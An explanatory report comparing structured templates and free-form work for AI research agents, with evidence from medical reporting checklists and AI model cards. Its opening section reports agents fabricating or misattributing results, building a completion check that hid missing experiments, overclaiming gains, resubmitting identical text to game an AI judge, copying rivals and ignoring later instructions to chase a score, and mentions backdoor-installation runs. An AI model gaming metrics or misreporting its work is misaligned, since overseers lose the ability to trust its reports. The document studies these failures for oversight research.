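# Structured Report Formats and Free-Form Exploration in AI-Generated Research

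## What is there to oversee in AI research, and where can structure be imposed?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. Most such agents work in machine learning and other computational fields, where experiments need only code and computing time, and they now produce research faster than people can read it. The overseer is the person or program that must decide whether to trust an agent's research and act on it. A template is any fixed form that the research or its report must follow, while free-form work has no required steps, fields or layout. Templates should make research easier to check, but critics worry that they also make models reason worse, narrow what agents try, and produce reports that look complete but are wrong.

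### What a run leaves behind

A human research project usually produces a paper and perhaps some code, while an agent's run also leaves detailed logs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, built a benchmark with scientists from US national laboratories that requires these logs. The agent receives a published paper, its code and data, and a follow-up direction that one of the paper's authors proposed, and it must submit a new paper, the code behind it and the execution logs. The logs matter because they contain the ideas and intermediate results that a paper omits. As Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-Endedness Bench*, an agent's log preserves all of its messages and commands and the output of each command, while even a careful lab notebook captures only part of a human's reasoning. However, outsiders often cannot see this material. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues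 (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

The overseer first wants to know whether the agent ran the experiment it describes, and often it did not. Lee and colleagues had nine agents attempt 15 open problems each, and an AI judge checked the 135 submissions against conditions that the scientists had reviewed. The integrity check failed 114 of them. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never completed (many failed in several ways). In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernel functions at two settings, but wrote a launch script that covered them at only one. It then built its completion check from the script's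 own list of experiments, so the check showed 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned experiments were missing.

The figure of 114 depends partly on the judge. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and setup in *Beyond fabrication*, twice as many passed. They also labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run, so the failures seem to consist mostly of misattributed numbers rather than numbers with no source.

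An agent can also run an experiment exactly as described and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Sakana's The AI Scientist, an early system that automated research from idea to manuscript. The agent tried to make neural-network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and the agent presented this as improved training efficiency. Such overclaiming seems common. Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing agent runs and found that only 16–29% of the improvements the agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results.

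Oversight also needs to cover what the agent tried but left out of its report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two open-source systems an invented classification task with deliberately corrupted test labels, so that a valid method should not score much above a known ceiling. Some reported scores exceeded it because the systems had substituted a smaller sample or made up their own dataset, which some of the papers did not mention. The systems had not peeked at the test data. Both systems also used test scores to choose which experiments to report, favoring strong test results even when the training and validation results were weak. A human who runs many analyses and publishes the one that worked makes the same mistake, but an agent can run far more analyses.

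Finally, the overseer has to ask whether the question was the right one, and a perfect log may be of little help with that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies, on which reasonable experts may disagree. The paper is concerned with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers in this field can't safely deploy a dangerous model to measure how it behaves, so they measure stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge how much the results tell them. That judgment can be wrong even if every number is correct. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that an evaluator can examine a piece of research or the process that produced it, including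 the AI itself, and expects the evaluation of automated alignment research to mix the two.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes encountering most of these problems in its own experiments. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric that would score them. They submitted findings as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code repository that others can read and comment on. Each pull request contained a hypothesis and a result, and received a score on a public leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests.

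Reading them all was slow, so the team also used "check-ins". Researchers copied a worker's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. A judge model then rated from 0 to 100 how well the worker's goal and behavior matched what the researchers wanted.

In the first case study, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts (red, dog and triangle, for example) so that it could fill in the missing members of a bundle while staying coherent. Scores climbed steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. But the check-ins showed that one worker had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and begun optimizing against the held-out one, which was supposed to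 provide an independent test. A third had decided that the held-out scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicate pull requests in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. None of this ruined the run, but the team thinks subtle cheating is the kind most worth catching. It suspects that researchers who have already formed an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

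The backdoor run went better, partly by accident. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, and the agents had to install one that would survive later fine-tuning. The metric saturated almost at once, so the agents had no score left to improve. They devised harder tests, worked against those, and found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. The team calls this by far its most successful run, and thinks the agents pursued the intent of the task because they could no longer optimize the metric. That is plausible, and a rerun with one fewer worker went much the same way, but nobody ran the same task with a working metric for comparison. The output was also hard to follow. For example, one pull request title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

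In the last case study, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. AI judges scored the drafts. The workers soon noticed that the same content could score 5.75 or 3.0, and began resubmitting identical text, hoping for a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and supplied a draft written by a human colleague. Each time, the workers returned to resubmitting because they prioritized their original instruction to maximize the score over the later ones. The researchers wanted new evidence and a better argument, but the score measured neither very well.

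A rerun with a different model produced the same behavior, and the researcher dismissed it entirely. This was also a misreading, in the opposite direction from the first, because the check-ins found stretches of real work. One worker, after restarting with a fresh context, stopped resubmitting its rivals' drafts and gathered data from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. When it later lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to focusing on its score.

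These are three case studies, and the team suspects that fixing the blog post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the cheating. One reader of the post also questioned the check-ins, objecting that an answer to a direct question is the weakest kind of signal and that asking a worker to imagine there was no competition could itself change its behavior. The pull requests would be better evidence because they record what the workers did. Another reader suggested a more structured submission, which Arcadia's runs did not test, in which the research agent would hand in instructions and a separate agent would have to build the scored solution from them, so that vague instructions would fail.

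### Checklists, schemas, bundles and free-form work

A checklist sets out items that a reader can mark as present or absent. Ding and colleagues propose one for research agents. One item requires authors to state how many attempts the system made and what rule they used to choose the reported result; 67% of the 24 systems in the survey met it. A reporting guideline, such as CONSORT for randomized medical trials, is a checklist for reports of one kind of study.

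A schema is stricter because it is a template that a program can check, with a list of required fields and the kind of value each must hold. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for scientific claims. If an agent wrote that its method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, the record for that sentence would have an identifier, the text of the claim, a pointer to the experiment log, and the exact row and value that supposedly support it. A checking program would then attach a verdict, such as "unsupported", with the claimed and logged values side by side. The record gives a reviewer something definite to check, though the paper is explicit that filling in the fields does not make the claim true.

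An artifact bundle is a package of a study's claims, code, raw results and history, linked to one another. The links preserve provenance, the record of where a claim or number came from and who or what produced it. A modest example is the ".science" package in *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which saves a research session so that another user can import and inspect it, even if it hasn't been turned into a finished publication.

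The restarted Arcadia worker is a small example of free-form work. Nobody had told it to gather forum data or specified the order of its steps or the layout of its findings.

### Procedure, answer and record

A designer can impose structure on the procedure, on the answer while the model is reasoning, or on the record of the work. These are quite different, but people arguing about templates tend to treat them as one thing.

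Structure on the procedure governs which steps the agent takes and in what order, most clearly when the agent must follow a prescribed workflow. Luo and colleagues note that the first version of The AI Scientist wrote its experiments from ready-made code templates, which limited its flexibility. The second version dropped the templates and explored a branching tree of possible experiments. Lee and colleagues took an intermediate approach, fixing the experimental setting so that results would stay comparable with the original paper but leaving the choice of method to the agent.

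Requiring a format for the answer constrains the model while it is still working something out. A developer may require the model to reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The strictest version is constrained decoding, in which software prevents the model from generating any token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) that would break the format. The format tax is a model's accuracy when it answers in free form minus its accuracy when a format is required.

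Structure can be imposed on the record that the agent, or the software around it, keeps during the work or assembles afterwards. Yin and colleagues favor a log that the system can add to but not edit, so that when an agent discards a candidate or revises a claim, the earlier version stays visible. A package that the agent assembles at the end may omit those events. An agent that writes its own history can also claim to have foreseen a surprising result, which Shi and colleagues call timeline forgery. They guard against it by tying each statement to the step where it first appeared in a log that the agent did not write.

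Evidence about imposing structure at one of these places does not settle its effects at the others. A model might lose accuracy on a math problem when it has to reason inside JSON fields, but lose nothing when it fills in the same fields after solving the problem. Two-pass generation tries to avoid this loss by having the model answer freely first and then put the answer into the required format. So even if an experiment finds that a required format greatly lowers accuracy, an overseer can learn little from it about the harm a structured report would do at the end of a project. Likewise, good records may help a checker find errors even if a rigid workflow would have kept the agent from finding anything interesting.

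These categories overlap somewhat. Some of the tasks in Lee and colleagues' benchmark required a timestamped plan file before the evaluation runs, which creates a record but also forces the agent to plan before it tests. Requiring a record also does not guarantee getting one. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, although the agents had received the requirements at the start.

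### Two ways of seeing it

Supporters of templates begin with how much work it takes to check research. Rasheed and colleagues count an agent's research as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The people who uncovered the false efficiency result had to spend hours piecing it together from code and logs, because logs record what ran but not which evidence is supposed to support which claim. If a template has required fields, a program can find omissions. Yin and colleagues imagine a reviewer who asks for every final claim that lacks evidence, or every accepted candidate that no independent evaluator has judged, without reading thousands of log entries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for two connected records of each discovery, a conventional paper for people and a structured account for machines.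 On this view, a good template need not restrict what the agent explores as long as it makes the agent record what it did, including the failed attempts that polished papers rarely mention. Keeping such records takes effort, but Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking by hand afterwards can easily take more effort than the research did.

Supporters of open-ended work point out that nobody knows in advance what research will find, so a form written beforehand can only cover what its designer expected. Much of the work that matters is fuzzy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, and no field on a form captures whether a question was worth asking. A required field can also become another target for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors among those that reviewers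 are least likely to catch, and an agent that will resubmit identical text to please a judge may also fill in a form just to please its reader. Supporters can cite Arcadia's best run, in which the agents had no usable metric to optimize, and Shi and colleagues' finding that on 9 of 10 tasks the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the view that agents should stay free to change course late. Someone other than the agent can often add structure afterwards. Shi and colleagues convert ordinary logs into a graph that links each statement to the actions that tested it, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues trace a paper's numbers through whatever result files the agent left.

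## Did reporting checklists improve reports of medical trials?

Medical researchers have had a shared template for reporting trials since 1996, and several groups have run randomized experiments to test whether such templates improve what authors write. The results are mixed and seem to depend on what happens to the checklist after the author receives it.

### What CONSORT requires

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients receive which treatment, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. But if the authors write only that they randomized the patients, readers can't tell whether the doctors who enrolled them could guess the next assignment and steer sicker patients away from it. Doctors may be unable to reproduce a treatment that the paper barely describes, and researchers who pool results from many trials may have to leave the trial out.

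Trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors responded in 1996 with CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, and have updated it three times. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

The checklist now has 30 items. Authors must say who generated the random sequence for assigning treatments, what method they used, and how the sequence was hidden until each patient had a treatment (for example, in sealed, opaque containers or by a central computer). They must also list the outcomes they chose in advance and define each precisely. For blood pressure, the report should specify, for example, the average change in systolic pressure from the start of the trial to a stated time point. Otherwise, researchers who measured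 blood pressure in several ways on several dates could report whichever result looked best. Authors must disclose and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis they had not planned. They must also report how many participants in each group joined, received the intended treatment and entered the main analysis, and give the reasons for any losses.

CONSORT is a fairly loose template. Authors can put the information anywhere in the article and follow the journal's usual layout. CONSORT structures the report rather than the trial itself, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to score a trial's quality. A trial in which everyone knew who received which treatment can satisfy the item on blinding by reporting that fact. Still, researchers who know what they will have to report may plan more carefully.

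For the 2025 revision, the CONSORT group surveyed 317 people over three rounds and then convened 30 experts. The group added seven items, revised three and deleted one. A new section on open science covers the trial's registration, its protocol and statistical plan, and access to data and code. Authors must now explain how they handled missing data and whom they counted in each analysis. Another new item covers the treatment patients actually received, including who delivered it and whether patients kept to it.

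### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The largest body of evidence comes from comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a review for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review included 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and used 27 measures of completeness, most of them single checklist items.

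Trial reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' 1% level. The largest gain on a single item was in allocation concealment, the hiding of upcoming treatment assignments. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). They were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers generated the random sequence or chose the sample size, but no more likely to describe the treatments precisely.

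This evidence is weaker than readers might assume from the total of 16,604 trials. The allocation concealment figure comes from 2,396 trials in 16 evaluations, and most other comparisons between the two groups of journals used far fewer evaluations.

None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. A journal that endorses it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have improved over time for other reasons. Three of the review's five authors disclose that they led the development of CONSORT, but they also openly acknowledge these weaknesses in the evidence. Hopewell and colleagues also accept that the comparison cannot prove causation.

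Another problem is that Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT whether it required a completed checklist or merely recommended the guideline in an editorial or in its instructions to authors. They could not find out whether editors checked anything. If many of these journals only recommended the guideline, the comparison may understate what a well-enforced checklist could do. Evidence for reporting guidelines more generally is weaker still. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review by Stevens and colleagues that examined nine guidelines and reached no clear conclusion on whether endorsement is associated with fuller reports.

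Reporting also remained poor in absolute terms. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 trials indexed in December 2006, ten years after CONSORT first appeared. Three quarters of the reports did not explain how the researchers concealed allocation, and 47% did not define the primary outcome, the main result a trial is meant to be judged by.

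### Attaching a checklist

The biggest randomized test took place in animal research, where the reporting guideline is ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments). Many journals endorsed ARRIVE after its publication in 2010, but the papers did not improve much. Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested a stronger policy at the journal PLOS ONE in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019). They randomized 1,689 manuscripts, and for half of them the journal required authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist before the manuscript could go forward, giving the page where they had addressed each item. The other half went through the usual process. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

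The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored these without knowing which group each belonged to. No manuscript in either group met all 38 parts of the guideline. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant parts with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only one part improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of manuscripts met with the checklist and 52.1% without it. This may be because authors can easily add a sentence on lighting, temperature and food after an experiment is finished, but cannot add random assignment then.

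Authors who had not randomized could still have said so, and a few more may have addressed the question. In an exploratory comparison, 41.5% of manuscripts in the checklist group stated whether the animals had been randomly assigned, compared with 29.1% in the control group. Hair and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. They had designed the trial to detect rises of about 20 percentage points in a single part, so it could easily have missed smaller gains. Even so, the policy achieved little, since the typical paper remained below 40%, and it added about three days to the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

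The policy was also not strictly mandatory. If authors ignored two requests, the manuscript still went forward, as happened with 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group. Excluding those papers made little difference to the results. More importantly, nobody at the journal compared completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could list a page that did not contain the required item without consequence. Research agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark were also told the requirements and still did not produce adequate records.

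The ARRIVE checklist may have been too long or too general. The WebCONSORT trial by Hopewell and colleagues tested a quicker way to use the CONSORT guidance. CONSORT has extensions for particular designs and treatments, such as trials that randomize whole clinics or trials of acupuncture, and an author may need to combine several of them. The WebCONSORT website automatically combined them into one customized list. Editors at 46 journals sent authors to the site when they asked for revisions, and the software randomly gave each author either the full tool or a version that only produced a diagram of patient numbers.

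The revised papers reported an average of 51% of the selected items with the tool and 47% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2 to 10 percentage points). The trial was less precise than planned because editors had included many authors whose studies were not randomized trials. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but the tool's customized list clearly did not improve the papers greatly.

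### Guiding the writing

Journals ask for a checklist after the manuscript is finished, when researchers are probably reluctant to revise it. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (2015), Barnes, Boutron and colleagues tested whether the same guidance works better during the first draft. They recruited 41 master's and doctoral students and gave each the protocol of a different real trial. The students had four hours to write six parts of the methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, they used a tool named COBWEB, which showed the relevant CONSORT item, bullet points on what to include, and an example of good reporting above the text box. For the other three, they had only an empty text box.

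Assessors who did not know which parts the students had written with the tool gave those parts an average of 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, against 5.0 for the others. Descriptions of the trial's design scored 8.1 with the tool and 2.7 without it, and descriptions of randomization scored 8.4 and 4.6. There was no clear gain for blinding or outcomes, which the students already described relatively well without the tool. The parts written with the tool were also more complete than the corresponding parts of the original papers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, but for this comparison the assessors knew which texts were the published ones.

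Working researchers probably would not gain as much from the tool. The students had one task in a supervised session, and the assessors scored them on the same details that the tool had prompted them to include. A student who pointed out that the protocol lacked a detail received full credit. This scoring suits an exercise in transferring information, but a researcher writing up a real trial may not remember the missing detail or may prefer not to mention it. Barnes and colleagues also did not measure whether the fuller text was harder to read.

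Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a similar idea under ordinary conditions. They randomized 130 authors who were starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word document that listed the appropriate guideline's items under the usual headings of a paper, and half were advised to use the guideline. The researchers promised everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript.

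Most authors never sent a manuscript, so the analysis covered only 37. On average, manuscripts fully reported 57% of items with the template and 50% without. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 18, so the template might have been useless or quite helpful. When partial credit counted as full credit, the averages were 75% and 71%. The dropout is also informative, because authors can ignore a template in a Word file far more easily than students can ignore one in a supervised room.

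The free check may have helped more. All eighteen follow-up survey respondents who had received their feedback before submitting to a journal said they had changed their manuscripts in response. Struthers and colleagues did not confirm this by comparing versions of the manuscripts, and the authors who stayed in the trial were probably more motivated than those who left.

### Having someone check

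A journal could try to enforce a checklist with little effort by asking its peer reviewers to do it. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomized trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an email listing ten important items that authors often report badly. The email asked them to check for each item and request whatever was missing.

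The email to reviewers made no clear difference. In the trial at seven journals that publish trial results, the published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In the other trial, which covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers already have enough to do, and may know the guidelines no better than the authors. Reviewers may also have asked for changes that the authors did not make properly. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

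*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that included 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, all submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist. For half of them, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well and had worked on reporting guidelines for two years used the checklist to find the relevant passages. The student judged whether eight core items were adequately reported and wrote specific requests to the authors. If they had called their trial "double-blind", for example, the student might ask exactly who was blinded. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

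Despite the completed checklists, the manuscripts began with an average of 4.35 adequate items out of eight in the intervention group and 4.85 in the control group. After one round of review, the averages were 7.01 and 5.68. After adjustment for starting scores, the expert's check added 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine intervention manuscripts that their authors returned had all eight items. No control manuscript reached that score unless it had started there.

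The sample was small, with only 24 manuscripts at one journal. The journal rejected six of them before revision, so the main analysis used estimated final scores for those six. Among the 18 that authors revised, the benefit was somewhat larger, at 1.75 items. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far other evidence supports the result. Speich and colleagues write that two trials of expert checking showed a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues write that the earlier one, in which a statistician did the checking, had only a slight effect.

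A natural explanation for these results is that a checklist works when someone enforces it or when it guides the writing, but does little when authors merely attach it. The trial by Blanco and colleagues tests enforcement most directly, because both groups had attached a checklist but only one had an expert who used it. The result also helps explain why emailing reviewers to request enforcement failed, since no one was made responsible for it. A supervised exercise gave good evidence that checklists help when they guide the writing, but the result from real authors was inconclusive.

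Evidence from ten *Nature* journals fits this explanation poorly. Hair and colleagues cite findings that reporting improved at these journals, relative to comparable ones, after they began requiring a checklist at the first revision. The comparison was not randomized, and editors may have followed up on the answers, but it is a reason not to dismiss required checklists entirely. The trials also differed in checklist length as well as enforcement. Blanco and colleagues asked for eight items, while the checklist used by Hair and colleagues had 38 parts, and authors may be more willing to fix a short list.

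The expert took an average of 87 minutes to check each manuscript for eight items. At that rate, checking every pull request from a typical Arcadia run would take about 290 hours. Even trained assessors can disagree about some items. In the ARRIVE trial, pairs of assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a title named the species, but their agreement on whether a paper specified its unit of analysis was no better than chance. A program could easily check titles for the species, but the checklist's designers would have to decide what counts as specifying the unit of analysis before a program could check for it.

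### Complete reports and correct reports

All of these experiments measured whether a report contained the required information, but a complete report can still be incorrect if that information doesn't match what the researchers planned and did. For example, a paper can fully specify the measure, analysis and time point for its primary outcome and still be misleading because the researchers had originally chosen a different outcome. An assessor who reads only the paper would mark the item as adequate.

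*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for this problem in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT. The team compared the outcomes in each paper with those that the trial's researchers had named before it began, in a protocol or, failing that, in a public registry. If a paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

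Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. The rates varied widely between journals, but some came from very few papers. The *BMJ*, for example, had the lowest rate for primary outcomes, 25%, based on one outcome out of four.

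Researchers may switch to outcomes that came out well, leading readers to mistake a lucky result for the result of a planned test. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives or estimate how often this happened in their sample. In an earlier systematic review they cite, the studies that examined this question found that switching favored statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

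The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors replied that researchers should be free to improve a trial's original plan if it turns out to be a poor one. This is true, but CONSORT allows such changes as long as the authors declare them. Editors also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. This is a fairer objection, because only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before they began, and for one trial the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. Still, a reader would want to know that the plan was unclear, and the authors could have said so in the paper.

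The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was listed as an endorser. This is another reason to be careful with comparisons like the one by Turner and colleagues, which depend heavily on what endorsing journals actually do.

A report can easily look complete but differ from the trial's plan, as a dispute over a hepatitis C drug trial showed. The researchers had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper's table gave results for "week 4", and the journal's editors cited it as proof that the outcome had been reported. But the table referred to the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. Anyone using a checklist of outcomes might have made the same mistake, and only a comparison with the original plan revealed it.

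Checking a trial in this way took the COMPare team between one and seven hours. The team also needed a second document that was written before the results were known and that the authors could not revise unnoticed. Trial registries serve this purpose because they date each entry and keep the earlier versions. A log that a research agent cannot edit could do the same, unlike a checklist that the agent fills in at the end.

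Complete reporting is still useful, because a checker can compare a claim with the trial's plan only if the report states the claim precisely. If a paper reports that a drug "improved symptoms" but not how or when they were measured, the checker may not be able to tell whether the claim matches the plan.

### CONSORT-AI

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT, in 2020. The extension applies to trials of interventions that involve an AI system, and was not designed for research that an AI system carries out. It exists because the general checklist covers what all randomized trials have in common, while some interventions need further detail. The article says that CONSORT has had a substantial positive effect on the quality of trial reports, which is a stronger claim than comparisons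 between journals can support.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely published trials of AI match the extension. Concordance measures how complete a report is. A high score would not by itself show that the guideline had helped, because careful authors may report the same details without using it.

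Authors also have to notice that an extension applies to their study. For more than a fifth of the manuscripts in the WebCONSORT trial, authors chose an extension that did not fit the study or missed one that did, even though the website offered a menu of extensions. Some trials need more than one extension. Researchers who tested an AI system by randomizing whole clinics would need the main checklist, the extension for that design and CONSORT-AI, and would have to work out for themselves where the three overlap.

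## What happened when AI developers were given templates?

AI developers adopted reporting templates much later than medical researchers, first for the models they release and then for their papers. Most studies of these templates lack a randomized control group, so their effects are harder to determine. However, developers post thousands of these documents online, so researchers can count which parts of a template they fill in voluntarily.

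### The model card

A model card is a short standard document that states what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The first section gives basic details, such as the model's developer, date and version. The second covers intended use, including uses the developer advises against. The next four describe the factors that might change how well the model works (such as the age of the people in a photograph, or the camera), the reasons for the choice of metrics, the evaluation data and the training data. The last three cover quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

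Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down results by group because an average can hide a serious failure. If a group makes up 5% of the test data, a model can be wrong about every member of it and still score 95%. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with collaborators showed that such systems, which companies were already using, made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

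Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were White, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. A developer who reports accuracy by sex and then by skin type can miss a failure in the same way, so the card is also meant to include results for combinations of groups.

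Like CONSORT, the model card is a loose template. Developers may adapt the sections to the model, leave out training data they cannot share, and keep proprietary methods private. The proposal also did not assign anyone to check the cards.

### What developers filled in

Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, encourages developers to attach a card to each one. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards were very uneven:

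| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A program found these sections by searching for keywords, so it may have missed discussions of a model's weaknesses under unusual headings. Still, the differences are large. They also make sense, because someone who has just trained a model has the training settings at hand, but has to do more work to evaluate it and may not want to advertise its flaws.

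Developers who did fill in the sections often left out the information Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for. Only about a quarter of the evaluation sections included performance scores, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. Liang and colleagues quote one that the model is "not intended for production", which is easy to write but gives no information about when the model fails.

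Hardly anyone filled in the section on environmental impact, but the share of cards that included it rose over time. The share with a training section also rose, while the other sections became less common. Software had written 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Developers had used automated tools that trained the model and also wrote part of its card, including its carbon emissions, so they did not have to remember the field or find the figure. A research agent's tools could fill in many fields in the same way, such as the number of attempts or the computing time, but no tool can measure whether a conclusion follows from the results.

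Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards matter to users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a full card for each, taking about 40 minutes per card. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the controls. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as among the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday also affected the controls and fell within three weeks of both uploads, which were only a week apart. With samples this small, chance could easily produce such a difference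 between the batches.

Downloads are also a strange measure of a model card's success. One purpose of a card is to warn people away from a model that doesn't suit their needs, so a good card might reduce downloads. The experiment did not measure whether users chose better models or avoided mistakes.

### System cards and the Transparency Index

Leading AI labs now document their major models in system cards, which are far longer than the model cards Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A system card describes how the lab tested a model, what it learned about the model's abilities and risks, and what safeguards it added. Each lab largely decides what to include and how to arrange it.

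The Foundation Model Transparency Index imposes structure from outside the companies. Its researchers list 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model, and score each company on how many it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, reports scores for 13 companies. The average was 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The scores are already dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind them, which include Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and both companies have since released newer ones.

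The average had been 58 the year before, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. Still, some of the decline reflected less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

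The rise in the previous year is better evidence about templates, because the indicators did not change between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team scored only what companies had already published. In 2024 it asked each company to submit a report covering the indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. This fits the evidence from medicine that a checklist works better when somebody follows up on it. But companies took part voluntarily, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

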